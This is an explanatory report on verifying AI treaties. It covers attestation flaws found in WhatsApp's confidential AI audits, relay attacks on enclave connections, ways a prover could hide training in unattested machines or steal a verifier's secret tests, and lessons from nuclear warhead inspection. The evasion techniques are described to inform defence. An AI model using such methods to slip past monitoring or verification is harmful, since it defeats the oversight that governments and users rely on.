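The phone can confirm which software the orchestrator started, but not whether that software is safe. The log gives researchers a chance to check its safety. Because phones accept only logged releases, Meta cannot give one user a special version without leaving a public record. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets the goal that any attempt to weaken the protection must either stop the system or "become publicly discoverable".

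A malicious release could therefore run for a while before anyone noticed. In its review, Trail of Bits treated malicious code as tolerable if someone would probably find it eventually. The risk of eventual discovery may deter a company that would lose its users' trust. A treaty verifier would need to find malicious code sooner, since a prover could finish a forbidden training run in a few months.

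The relay prevents Meta from choosing whose requests go to a compromised machine. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is compromised. If Meta could recognise a journalist's requests, it could send them all to that machine. If requests are instead spread at random, the journalist would have to make about 693 before there was an even chance that one had reached it. This protection fails if Fastly and Meta share what they know, which their contract forbids.

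Treaty inspectors could use the same method to hide among ordinary users. If they sent test questions through the relay, the prover would not know which requests it had to answer honestly. The relay would have to belong to someone the prover does not control, and the inspectors would still reach only machines that serve the public.

### Settings missing from WhatsApp's measurements

Six Trail of Bits consultants spent a total of 12 working weeks on the review, with full access to the source code. They treated Meta employees with physical access as possible attackers but did not attempt any physical attacks. They found 28 issues and rated eight as high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fully resolved 16 issues before launch and partly resolved four. The remaining eight issues were of low or informational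 severity.

Two of the serious flaws involved data that the measurement did not cover. The host supplied each confidential virtual machine with a disk of settings, which the machine read after the hardware measured its software. One settings file could make Linux load extra code. A Meta engineer could have disguised malicious code as one of the log's proofs and used it to replace the main program. The attestation report would have remained valid while the new program copied users' messages. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.

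The other flaw let the host add a fake device to the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The virtual machine would then give that device access to protected memory. Meta added a bootloader that verifies the tables. An attacker could have exploited either flaw without breaking any encryption or touching the chip. A treaty verifier would have to check for such gaps after every software update.

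The reports also weren't tied to a particular connection, so someone who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and connection keys and used them to impersonate the service indefinitely. Meta responded by including a random number from the phone in each report.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) also reports a high-severity flaw in which the machines running the language models did not verify the Nvidia chips' attestation. Meta fixed this too, but such a gap would be particularly serious in treaty verification.

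### What outsiders still could not check

One of the two serious issues that Meta only partly resolved was its lack of reproducible builds. Hess and colleagues give an example of a code change this could hide. The startup code compares a 32-byte hash of each component with the expected value. An engineer could alter it to compare only the first four bytes, with no visible effect in normal testing. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion (2^32) possible values, so a computer could produce variants of a malicious component until one matched. Meta later automated its builds so that it could trace each file to its source, but it was still working towards letting outsiders reproduce them.

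Meta shows its model weights only to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. The log contains a hash of these private files, but Hess and colleagues found that the hash covers the files' contents and order, not their names. Somebody could rename the files so that the software used the wrong one without changing the hash. Meta left this issue open and argued that the private files cannot add unmeasured code to the enclave. That priority is reasonable for protecting messages, but a treaty might depend on knowing exactly which model was running.

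Another open issue was that outsiders can see the length of an encrypted reply. A company could train a model to give unusually long answers whenever certain words appeared, and watch for long replies. Under a treaty, a prover could use the same method to learn about the verifier's secret safety tests.

Meta also hired another security company, NCC Group (2025), which mainly read source code and cautioned that no such review could be exhaustive. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC Group's work took 115 person-days and that its verdict on privacy was favourable, with warnings about critical dependencies. Researchers have since found another weakness in how the phone connects to the enclave.

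### Connections diverted to another machine

When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate that names the site. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) that protocols for connecting to enclaves often replace this certificate with an attestation report. The user then knows what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to any enclave running the same software. If the attacker has broken into one such enclave anywhere, every user who connects this way is at risk.

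In a relay attack, the phone sends a random number, which the attacker passes to a genuine enclave. The enclave puts the number into a new report, and the attacker passes the report back. The phone receives a valid, recent report from a genuine machine, but its encrypted connection ends at the attacker's computer.

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the connection's setup, using software that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. All seven were vulnerable. One was Meta's method of including the phone's random number, a fix meant to stop attackers from reusing old reports. Trail of Bits had accepted that fix, though it later recommended tying reports to the whole exchange that sets up the connection.

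The report can also include the enclave's public key for the connection, so that an attacker needs the matching private key to carry out the relay attack. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's updated design among those that do this, but still considers it vulnerable. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, an attacker could get the key from a well-built version only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues think the key might also leak through a software bug or poor random numbers, citing a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

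This disagreement matters less in a treaty than it does for WhatsApp, because the prover can reach the servers and most of WhatsApp's attackers cannot. A prover that extracted the connection key could receive the verifier's secret tests on an ordinary computer while a genuine enclave supplied the reports.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the two sides have set up the connection, so that the report can cover the keys that will protect the data. The software company Privasys switched to this approach in September 2026. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose another repair in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. Their system attests that the server's temporary connection key came from the protected machine, and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. Neither repair would help against a prover who had extracted the chip's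 attestation key and could sign any report.

### Lists of approved machines

A user with a secure connection to the right software still cannot tell who has physical access to the machine. Hess and colleagues found that signing keys extracted from AMD processors were freely available online, and that AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. WhatsApp accepted reports from any certified AMD chip, so a Meta engineer could have used one of the extracted keys to impersonate the service.

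Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. Outsiders can check the log for chips with known stolen keys, and Meta plans to add a cryptographic check that a machine is authorised. Trail of Bits considers the issue partly resolved.

Other services have adopted similar measures. Chuang and colleagues, who carried out the TEE.fail attack, report that enclave services seem to have moved towards checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. Some blockchain services are also approving individual processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, so that an attacker could divert a connection only to another of that organisation's machines.

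Users then have to trust whoever keeps the list and guards the machines. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that users of their proposed list would still depend on the cloud provider for physical protection. This arrangement may suit a blockchain network, because a large cloud company has more to lose from cheating than an anonymous operator. WhatsApp users gain less, because the list is kept by Meta, the company they wanted protection from.

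Hess and colleagues suggest ways to make Meta's physical security easier to check. Meta could lock the servers in sealed enclosures and have outside parties inspect the seals. Each server would hold the key for its certificate in temporary memory, and opening the enclosure would cut the power and erase the key. A treaty could use the same measures, but the verifier would have to help install and inspect them, because a list kept by the prover alone would give little assurance.

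### The case for reusing these checks

Gloria Z argues that a treaty auditor could build on private AI services, because the auditor's check would be very similar to the one a user's phone already makes. Both the user and the auditor need to know that an enclave is running specific, unaltered software, although the user wants that software to keep prompts private and the auditor wants it to follow safety rules. A company could let the auditor request attestations from all its deployments without revealing any prompts.

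The measured software could send every prompt through a safety filter and refuse unauthorized users. It could also record how much computation each job used and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. If the filter flagged a conversation, another private AI system could decide how to respond. Outsiders could use similar checks to confirm that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

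The argument is also economic. Governments would struggle to make companies install expensive inspection equipment, but companies already pay for attestation, public logs and outside audits because customers want privacy. Meta, for example, paid for two long WhatsApp audits and fixed most of the serious flaws, and a treaty auditor could reuse much of that work.

Commercial demand probably will not pay for everything a treaty needs. Gloria Z expects companies to gain little from making their services secure against the most powerful attackers. The largest models also have to run across many chips, and companies may not want a rival state to read the software that makes these models fast. The weights can probably stay secret, since an auditor can check the program without knowing every number it multiplies. Gloria Z is less sure that the auditor could judge the program if parts of it were secret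 too.

The UK AI Security Institute's pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined is encouraging evidence that a government body and a developer can agree on such tests and make them work. But the participants were cooperating, and none had a reason to extract a key or substitute a different model. A trial closer to treaty conditions would give one side possession of the machine and reward it for cheating undetected.

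### How much work a second virtual machine could hide

Even a perfectly secure service would not solve the problem of completeness, because the operator could start a second, unattested virtual machine beside the attested one. In Gloria Z's example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, a hidden 1% running at full use would perform 10^17 operations a second and reach MIRI's strict threshold of 10^24 operations in about 116 days.

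Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, because they wait for data from memory and from one another. At 40% use, the hidden chips' combined rate falls to 4 × 10^16 operations a second, and the prover needs 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. The prover could offset most of the delay by hiding more chips.

| Hidden GPUs out of 10,000 | Time to 10^24 operations at full use | Time at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
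| 10 (0.1%) | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 100 (1%) | 116 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 (10%) | 12 days | 29 days |

On these figures, a verifier could miss at most 79 GPUs and still keep hidden work below 10^24 operations a year, assuming 40% use. That is about 0.8% of the GPUs in this data centre, but less than 0.1% of those in one with 100,000. Faster chips would lower the limit.

The verifier could require every GPU to appear in the attestation of an approved virtual machine. But the operator can shut down a virtual machine at any time, use its GPUs for something else and restart it before the next check. Diverting each GPU for about 14 minutes a day would use 1% of the data centre's capacity. Training in such short sessions would be awkward, and frequent checks at random times would make the diversion harder to hide.

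Gloria Z suggests testing what is in a GPU's memory. The verifier asks for a quick calculation that uses the approved model's weights, and a GPU that has replaced them with another model cannot load them back in time to answer. This would make it harder to switch models between checks, though the verifier would need to know how quickly a GPU that still holds the weights should respond.

Chips also have performance counters that record how much work they do, and a verifier could compare the counts with the declared jobs. But private AI services have good reason to switch these counters off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list disabled counters among an enclave's protections, and Gloria Z cites an attack, CounterSEVeillance, that used counters to learn secrets from inside AMD's confidential virtual machines. Counters used for treaty verification would have to report totals too coarse to reveal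 anything about a prompt but accurate enough to show that 1% of the work was missing.

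## Nuclear warhead inspection equipment built for mutual distrust

Weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. An inspector wants to know whether a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead, but the warhead's owner cannot let the inspector learn its design. Designers of the measuring equipment cannot assume, as users of commercial enclaves do, that both sides trust its manufacturer.

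Past treaties largely avoided the problem of inspecting warheads by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to check individual ones. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to prove to another, under an arms-control agreement, that it has dismantled a nuclear weapon. The evidence on this equipment therefore comes from prototypes and demonstrations.

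### A measurement with a yes-or-no answer

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector beside a warhead can count the rays at each energy, and the resulting spectrum identifies the material. The spectrum can also reveal how much there is and how it is arranged. An information barrier encloses the detector's electronics, analyses the spectrum automatically and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

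An attribute system checks whether an object has agreed properties. The Russian-built AVNG, for example, tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether it contained more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. A template system compares the object's spectrum with one recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. Yan and Glaser write in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat. But a template contains secrets, so the two sides have to protect it between inspections.

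The country that owns the warhead, called the host, corresponds to the prover in AI verification, and the inspector corresponds to the verifier. Under earlier treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) explains that the host must supply the equipment for a classified measurement because protecting the warhead's design comes first. The inspector therefore has to rely on a machine supplied by the party under suspicion.

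### The last private inspection

Before the two sides use a device, the host checks that it will not leak secrets (certification), and the inspector checks that it will report accurate results (authentication).

A host could cheat with a hidden switch that lets a device work correctly during tests and give false results in use. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) warns that performance tests will not detect such a switch. The trigger could be almost anything the host controls. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Pitts and colleagues, 2001) mentions how long someone holds down a button, the value of a bar code and the weight of the container. The inspector could also cheat, by hiding a component that stores or transmits the spectrum.

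Each side therefore wants to be the last to examine the device, and to do so in private. The host's technicians can add a switch if they have the device after the inspector has finished, while the host can no longer be sure that the device contains no transmitter if the inspector has it last. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls certification "a prime opportunity for tampering" by the host, whose experts may have the device to themselves.

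Tolk notes that inspectors can take a device away for laboratory tests only before it has measured anything sensitive. After an inspection, the device may hold secrets.

### Random choice among identical devices

A procedure from Los Alamos National Laboratory lets the host be the last to examine the equipment in private, but not choose which device is used. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose that the two sides first design the device together. The host then certifies several identical copies in private. The inspector randomly picks one for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle. Any remaining copies are kept as spares under joint seal. The two sides test the chosen copy together before using it.

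Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and dismantles the other nine. If the host has altered one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspector uses it and a 90% chance that the inspector dismantles it and finds the alteration. If the host has altered two or more, at least one goes to the laboratory, where the inspector is certain to find the alteration.

Dismantling nine devices for every inspection would be expensive, so suppose instead that the inspector dismantles four and seals five as spares. If the host has altered k copies, the chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and finds no others is

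k/10 × C(10 − k, 4) / C(9, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Altered copies out of ten | Inspector uses an altered copy and finds none | Inspector finds an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 8% | 83% |
| 5 | 2% | 98% |

The host does best by altering two copies, but the chance of discovery is then six times the chance of success.

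Kowitt and colleagues describe the same idea with the roles reversed. The inspector supplies n copies, and the host checks all but two, destroying them in the process. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. This is the chance that two particular copies both survive, so it applies to an inspector who needs two altered devices. A single altered copy has a 2/n chance of surviving, or 20% for ten copies.

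These figures assume that a laboratory will recognise an altered device. If a chipmaker has built an undetectable switch into every copy, then s is zero in the earlier sampling formula, and dismantling more copies will not reveal it.

MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both governments are committed to the agreement, which excludes the covert adversary that an AI treaty would have to deter. They expect reciprocity to restrain a host, since the host will be the inspector on the next visit. Reciprocity could also restrain two countries that inspect each other's AI data centres, though a large enough secret advantage might outweigh it.

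### Seals, shielding and simple circuits

After a device is randomly selected, it has to stay unchanged until the inspection. MacArthur and colleagues think inspectors would find it extremely difficult to keep control of the device because it remains in the host's building. Inspectors therefore depend on tamper-evident cases and seals, and on cameras that monitor the equipment between visits.

Designers also try to leave few places to hide a switch. Geelhood and colleagues recommend little or no operating system, no unused ports, and complete documentation of every part. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a paper mainly from a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, proposes two-layer circuit boards so that an inspector can see every connection without X-rays.

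Kryukov and colleagues accept that a chip might still contain a hidden switch, so they also try to prevent anyone from triggering it. Their design puts the processor in a shielded housing with sensors that reset it and destroy its data if they detect a suspicious signal. They decided against jamming such signals because a transmitter inside the device would arouse suspicion. The display waits a fixed time before showing the result, because the analysis time could reveal something about the warhead's composition.

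Shielding cannot block everything, because the detector has to receive radiation from an object that the host provides. The host might be able to use an unusual pattern of that radiation as the trigger.

### The Trusted Radiation Identification System

Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, built the Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, between 1999 and 2001. It has two identical small computers separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer reads the detector, reduces the spectrum to 17 numbers and compares them with a template. The "black" computer runs the keypad and display. Once a measurement begins, the two computers exchange only numbered codes, sent as light through pinholes in the plate. The black computer displays a fixed message for each code, so a fault in one computer alone should not release the spectrum.

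Sandia sealed both computers in a welded steel case. Metal crystallises in a random pattern as a weld cools, and this pattern identifies each case like a fingerprint. In about ten minutes, a scanner that induces electric currents in the steel could check the pattern and look for drilled holes.

TRIS also has a check that resembles attestation. The inspector enters a number, and each computer uses it to compute a hash of its own software. The inspector compares the hashes with those from an identical device whose software is known to be correct. This check requires no vendor's signature, but the computer under examination still produces the hash, and a hidden circuit might be able to fake it. TRIS signs the templates with a key generated from two random numbers, one from each side, so neither side can work out the key alone.

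Yan and Glaser report that TRIS reliably identified various types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant. But its security was incomplete. In *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010) acknowledge that the unit that digitised the detector's signals was outside the sealed case, and that the software check did not cover the data in one programmable chip. Years later, the WhatsApp audit found a similar gap in Meta's measurements.

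Sandia's second version fixed both problems. Merkle and colleagues also tried a faster way to examine the case, using a flash of heat. Within seconds, this method revealed all but the smallest of the expertly repaired drill holes.

The Russian laboratory had also evaluated Sandia's processor. Kryukov and colleagues ruled out ready-made computer boards of the type used in TRIS because they have many layers and need an operating system. TRIS would therefore not have met these Russian designers' requirements, although it satisfied its American designers.

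### The UK-Norway Initiative and the AVNG

The UK-Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first project in which a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them developed an information barrier together. The UK government says the team used radioactive cobalt-60 instead of weapon material so that both sides could discuss every technical problem freely.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes the two resulting prototypes. The first could confirm the presence of cobalt-60. The second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, using a simple 8-bit processor, and the team published its software and circuit diagrams. The project is good evidence that two governments can design such a device jointly, but weaker evidence that rivals could, since Britain and Norway are allies.

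The AVNG came closer to a test between rivals. Russian scientists developed it with support from two American weapons laboratories. In June 2009, they demonstrated it to experts from both countries at Sarov, Russia, using reference samples that contained kilograms of plutonium. China has worked on the problem independently, and one of its weapons institutes completed an information barrier for plutonium components in 2011.

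### A processor from the 1970s

At Princeton University, Kütt and Glaser took simplicity much further. Their device, IBX II, runs on an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed the chip and reconstructed its whole circuit.

An old chip has two advantages for a suspicious inspector. It has so little computing power that an elaborate hidden program would be hard to run on it, and its makers could not have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection system designed forty years later.

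IBX II counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection, and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. If M_i is the number measured in range i and T_i is the number in the template, the computer calculates

χ² = Σ (M_i − T_i)² / T_i.

For example, a range with 10,000 counts in the template and 10,300 in the measurement adds 300²/10,000 = 9 to the total. A total above an agreed limit means the object does not match.

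Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then another 150 times with a weak caesium-137 source added. The two sets of results were clearly distinct. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, so an inspector could realistically read all of it.

The experiment used small laboratory sources rather than weapon material. An inspector would also have to confirm that a chip labelled 6502 was genuine and not a modern imitation with extra circuits. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate X-ray microscopy and ways to establish a component's age.

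### Why nobody can show that a chip is clean

No government or laboratory has an accepted method of proving that an electronic system contains no hidden vulnerabilities. The basic reason, which Kryukov and colleagues gave in 2007, is that the documents available for a chip do not show the actual arrangement of its silicon, and even if they did, nobody could quickly confirm that a particular chip matched them. According to Kowitt and colleagues, a 2015 review by Yan and Glaser found that current inspection techniques cannot rule out undeclared logic among millions of tiny transistors. As of 2019, Kütt and Glaser knew of no information barrier that had satisfied both a host and an inspector, despite thirty years of research.

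Some researchers have therefore looked for better ways to find tampering. *Differential fuzz testing*, a method from software security, involves feeding a device many varied inputs and comparing its responses with another device's. This may expose careless tampering, but probably not a switch triggered by a long secret code. A 64-bit code has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years.

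*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) presents a Sandia design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also has its own unit for receiving the result. The inspector no longer has to trust the host's software, but the host's hardware could still run the program incorrectly. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a more modest change, which puts the red and black computers in separate cases and turns their circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

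A third group has tried to keep secrets out of the electronics. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, passed neutrons through both the test object and a filter whose composition the inspector does not know. The detector records only their combined effect, so even a complete copy of its data would not reveal the object's design. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, made a passive sensor that does not need trusted electronics.

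Kowitt and colleagues combined a secret filter with a circuit of about 500 ordinary analogue parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to examine individually. The circuit has no software. It times neutrons as they travel through the object to a detector, which separates them by energy because slower neutrons have less energy and arrive later. Uranium-235 absorbs many 8.8-electronvolt neutrons, which arrive after about 56 microseconds. The circuit counts neutrons around that time and during a later period when uranium absorbs few of them, and discards the rest. The ratio of the first count to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises.

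The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations. Only 15 of the circuit's parts handle the raw signals that might contain secrets. Kowitt and colleagues caution that somebody could still tamper with a part before delivery. They have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, cables and power supply, and they have not tested the circuit against fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

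### From 4,237 transistors to 80 billion

Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, nearly 19 million times as many as the 6502. At one transistor per second, an inspector would need 71 minutes to check the 6502 and about 2,500 years to check the H100. Automated equipment would be faster, but it would have to resolve far smaller features on the H100 than on the 6502. A chip simple enough for an inspector to examine fully could not replace the H100, because it would be far too slow to run a large AI model.

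| Remedy | For a warhead measuring device | For an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Both sides can understand the whole device | Too late for existing chips, but possible for small devices added beside them |
| Random choice | Exposes altered copies | Can expose altered chips if a laboratory can recognise the alteration, but not a flaw hidden in every chip |
| Seals and cameras | Protect a few devices between inspections | Work in the same way, but must protect thousands of servers for years |
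| Complete inspection | Feasible for the simplest designs | Not feasible |
| Shielding against hidden signals | Feasible during a short measurement | Of limited use, because the chip must constantly receive data |
| A yes-or-no result | Enough to confirm a warhead | Enough for one agreed test, but not for a full account of the chip's work |

Random selection, seals and cameras transfer best from warhead inspection to AI chips because they do not require anyone to understand the whole chip. Inspectors would still need a way to recognise a tampered chip in the laboratory. Shielding transfers poorly because an AI service constantly receives prompts from outside, and any of them could contain a code that activates a hidden switch.

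Warhead inspectors also have the advantage of not needing to trust the warhead. It emits radiation that a separate device can measure, and imitating that radiation requires suitable nuclear material. An AI chip, by contrast, mainly produces data, which the prover can generate on another computer. A simple measuring device beside the chip could therefore receive false data even if the device itself is trustworthy.

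## Hardening existing AI chips with inspection and a neutral data centre

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative outlines two schemes for verifying what AI chips compute. One takes its evidence from network equipment, and the other from the AI chips that companies already own, using their confidential mode. In the second scheme, two rival governments would jointly inspect and continuously monitor the machines, and build and guard a separate data centre for checking the results.

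Both schemes are meant to let owners run computations that nobody else can observe, and later prove exactly and completely what those computations did. The initiative knows of no existing system that achieves this. It thinks current hardware could come close, and that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### Committing to data without revealing it

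The scheme relies on cryptographic commitments, which are usually hashes of data. The prover gives the hash to the verifier and keeps the data. If the prover later reveals the data, the verifier can recompute the hash to check whether the data has changed. Using several hash functions at once would protect against a weakness in any one of them.

A company could commit to a harmless set of documents and train its model on another, because a commitment does not show that the chips used the committed data. To prevent this, an agreed program inside the enclave would compute the commitments as it processed the data. The chip's attestation would show that this program had started, so the commitments would be only as trustworthy as the attestation.

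### One training run

Suppose a company with 10,000 AI chips wants to train a model under a treaty that bans certain biological data and limits total computation. Inspectors have already counted the chips and checked how they are connected.

The company first writes a training plan, which contains the data, the algorithm, its settings and the model's starting weights. For a new model, the starting weights must come from a source of random numbers that the verifier can check. Otherwise the company could secretly continue training an older model. The company then encrypts the plan and sends it to the neutral data centre, where the verifier's software searches it for banned data. If the training chips need a licence to run, the company receives one only when the plan passes.

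At regular intervals during training, the enclaves produce commitments to the code, the data and the model's weights. Both governments receive the commitments, while the company stores the full record, called a training transcript. The verifier could also test the unfinished model, but only with quick, automated methods. Running these tests on the company's machines would give the company a better chance of stealing the questions.

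After training, the company sends material from the transcript to the neutral data centre, where enclaves decrypt it and check it against the earlier commitments. The verifier's software then looks for banned data, adds up the computation and tests the finished model. Only the results leave the building, and the machines delete everything else.

The verifier can also repeat parts of the training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how the verifier would start from one set of saved weights, rerun the next segment of training and compare the result with the next saved set. The two may not match exactly, because AI chips can introduce small numerical differences. Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as medium and expect it to need one to five years of research and development.

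If the run lasts 120 days and the company saves the weights every half hour, there are 5,760 segments. Since the company has committed to all of them, the verifier can ask to see only a few, chosen at random. If 1% are false, 300 perfect checks again give about a 95% chance of detection. Those 300 segments are roughly 5% of the original computation, and 500 similar chips could redo them in about four months. Saving the weights more often would make the segments shorter and reduce the work of checking 300 of them.

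Repeating segments does not depend on the keys in the company's chips, so it could expose a false record even after an attack like TEE.fail. But Baker and colleagues warn that a company might construct a record that passes this check without doing the original work, and the verifier would need further tests to catch this. Repeating segments also cannot reveal a second training run that the company never recorded.

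A verifier who finds a violation after training may be too late to stop the company from using the model. The Oxford scheme can optionally have the enclaves encrypt the finished weights with two keys, one from each side, so that the company cannot use the model until the verifier finishes its tests and hands over its key. This would give the verifier some of the leverage that a cloud customer has. The encryption fails to protect the weights if the company can read them from memory beforehand. It also lets the verifier delay a model that may have cost a lot to train, which some states might refuse to accept.

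Some rules are harder to check this way. If a model uses the internet, data can enter and leave through outside services, and the Oxford initiative thinks this problem may have no solution. Changing a finished model takes relatively little computing power, so anyone with a copy of the weights could alter them on unmonitored chips.

### A building that neither side controls

The company's weights and the verifier's secret tests have to be brought together somewhere, and each side would worry about using a building the other controls. The Oxford initiative suggests a data centre run by a third country or an international body. Both sides would help build and guard it, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side might also reserve the right to erase or destroy every memory device inside if it feared an attack.

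This arrangement largely removes the danger of physical attack, which vendors exclude from their threat models. An attacker would need time alone with a server, and neither side's staff would have it. The building would resemble the guarded cloud data centres that vendors designed enclaves for, except that its guards would answer to both parties. The host country could still seize the building, but having several centres in different countries would prevent any one host from stopping all verification.

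The initiative thinks construction could start immediately, but says the main security problems have no publicly known robust solution. It calls the centre's feasibility "a major crux for the future of AI verification". Scher and Thiergart also consider mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Baker and colleagues propose dividing the building's security instead of sharing all of it. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the computers in an inner room. Someone the prover trusted would control the outer room, block cables and radio signals, and check that nobody carried out storage devices. The verifier could then buy its chips from a supplier it trusted. If a Chinese company had trained its model on Huawei chips, American inspectors could ask it to convert the code to run on the inspectors' hardware. The inspectors would not need to trust Huawei's keys for the tests,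 though they might still need those keys to establish what had happened during training.

Automated tests will sometimes give unclear results, and human assessors could then examine selected material and report a single yes or no. Nobody can erase an assessor's memory, so the Oxford initiative considers barring assessors from working for governments or major AI companies for some years. It also considers isolating them for years, but thinks this would be unworkable in most situations.

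A more ambitious option is to do the training itself in neutral data centres. The prover would no longer have the machines in its own building, and a state that left the treaty would risk losing them. That would make the treaty easier to verify and harder to abandon, but governments might be unwilling to put their most valuable computers abroad.

### Guarding the servers that do the training

If training stays in the prover's own data centre, the two sides need to know that nobody is tampering with its servers. Inspectors would examine the building and its hardware at the start, then return when the company replaced equipment, when the verifier demanded a visit, and at random. Between visits, the two sides could monitor the site with video and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors.

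Much of this is ordinary security equipment. Scher and Thiergart rate joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances and exits as highly feasible within two years, citing procedures from the START nuclear treaty. The main purpose of the cameras inside would be to detect anyone adding, removing or modifying chips.

These measures would make TEE.fail much harder to carry out. A jointly monitored camera would probably record anyone attaching the equipment, but the prover might already have extracted keys before the cameras arrived. Since Intel's certification keys change with the firmware version, an update after inspection should make earlier stolen keys useless, provided the verifier rejects reports from the old version. The update would not help against someone who had the underlying secret from which the chip derives its keys.

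If somebody had installed a DDRop device before the inspection, a camera outside the server would show nothing unusual. In the earlier example, a prover diverting 100 of its 10,000 chips would have to compromise 13 of 1,250 servers. Inspectors would need to open about 256 of the 1,250, or a fifth, to have a 95% chance of examining at least one compromised server. They would also have to recognise a modified memory module.

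Cameras would not stop Mior, which works through the hypervisor and startup firmware. The two governments could choose this software together and prevent the company from changing it. Baker and colleagues note that some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code to defend, whereas Linux has millions. One security expert they interviewed thought that, after extensive auditing, such a hypervisor would be suitable even for high-stakes uses.

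Agreed host software would also help with completeness, because the hypervisor could refuse to start an unrecorded virtual machine. But the verifier would have to know that the company had not replaced it between checks. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to establish this:

- a firmware update that permanently removes the option to disable secure boot
- a counter in the chip that advances whenever it runs without approved firmware
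- attestation requests at random times that the chip must answer quickly
- electricity meters that show whether the machine has operated continuously

The counter would probably require new chips. The other methods might work with existing ones, although Baker and colleagues note that previous attempts to make secure boot permanent had exploitable flaws.

Monitoring can also leak the prover's secrets. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, someone who measures an AI chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from the chip even when it is in confidential mode. Averages over longer periods don't pose the same risk. Both sides would therefore have to inspect the monitoring equipment and limit how much detail it records.

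Repairs are another difficulty. AI chips often fail, so a chip that stops responding is weak evidence of tampering. If an inspector had to attend every replacement, a large data centre might lose computing time waiting for inspectors.

### Taking chips to the laboratory

Cameras and guards cannot show whether someone altered a chip before it reached the data centre, so inspectors could send randomly chosen chips to a laboratory. Technicians would strip away a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the vendor's design.

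The examination destroys the chip, so examining 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million. If the prover has altered 100 of its 10,000 chips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 3% if the prover needs to alter only one chip. The Oxford initiative gives the example of a chip that lets an attacker into a trusted group of chips and exposes all the data they share.

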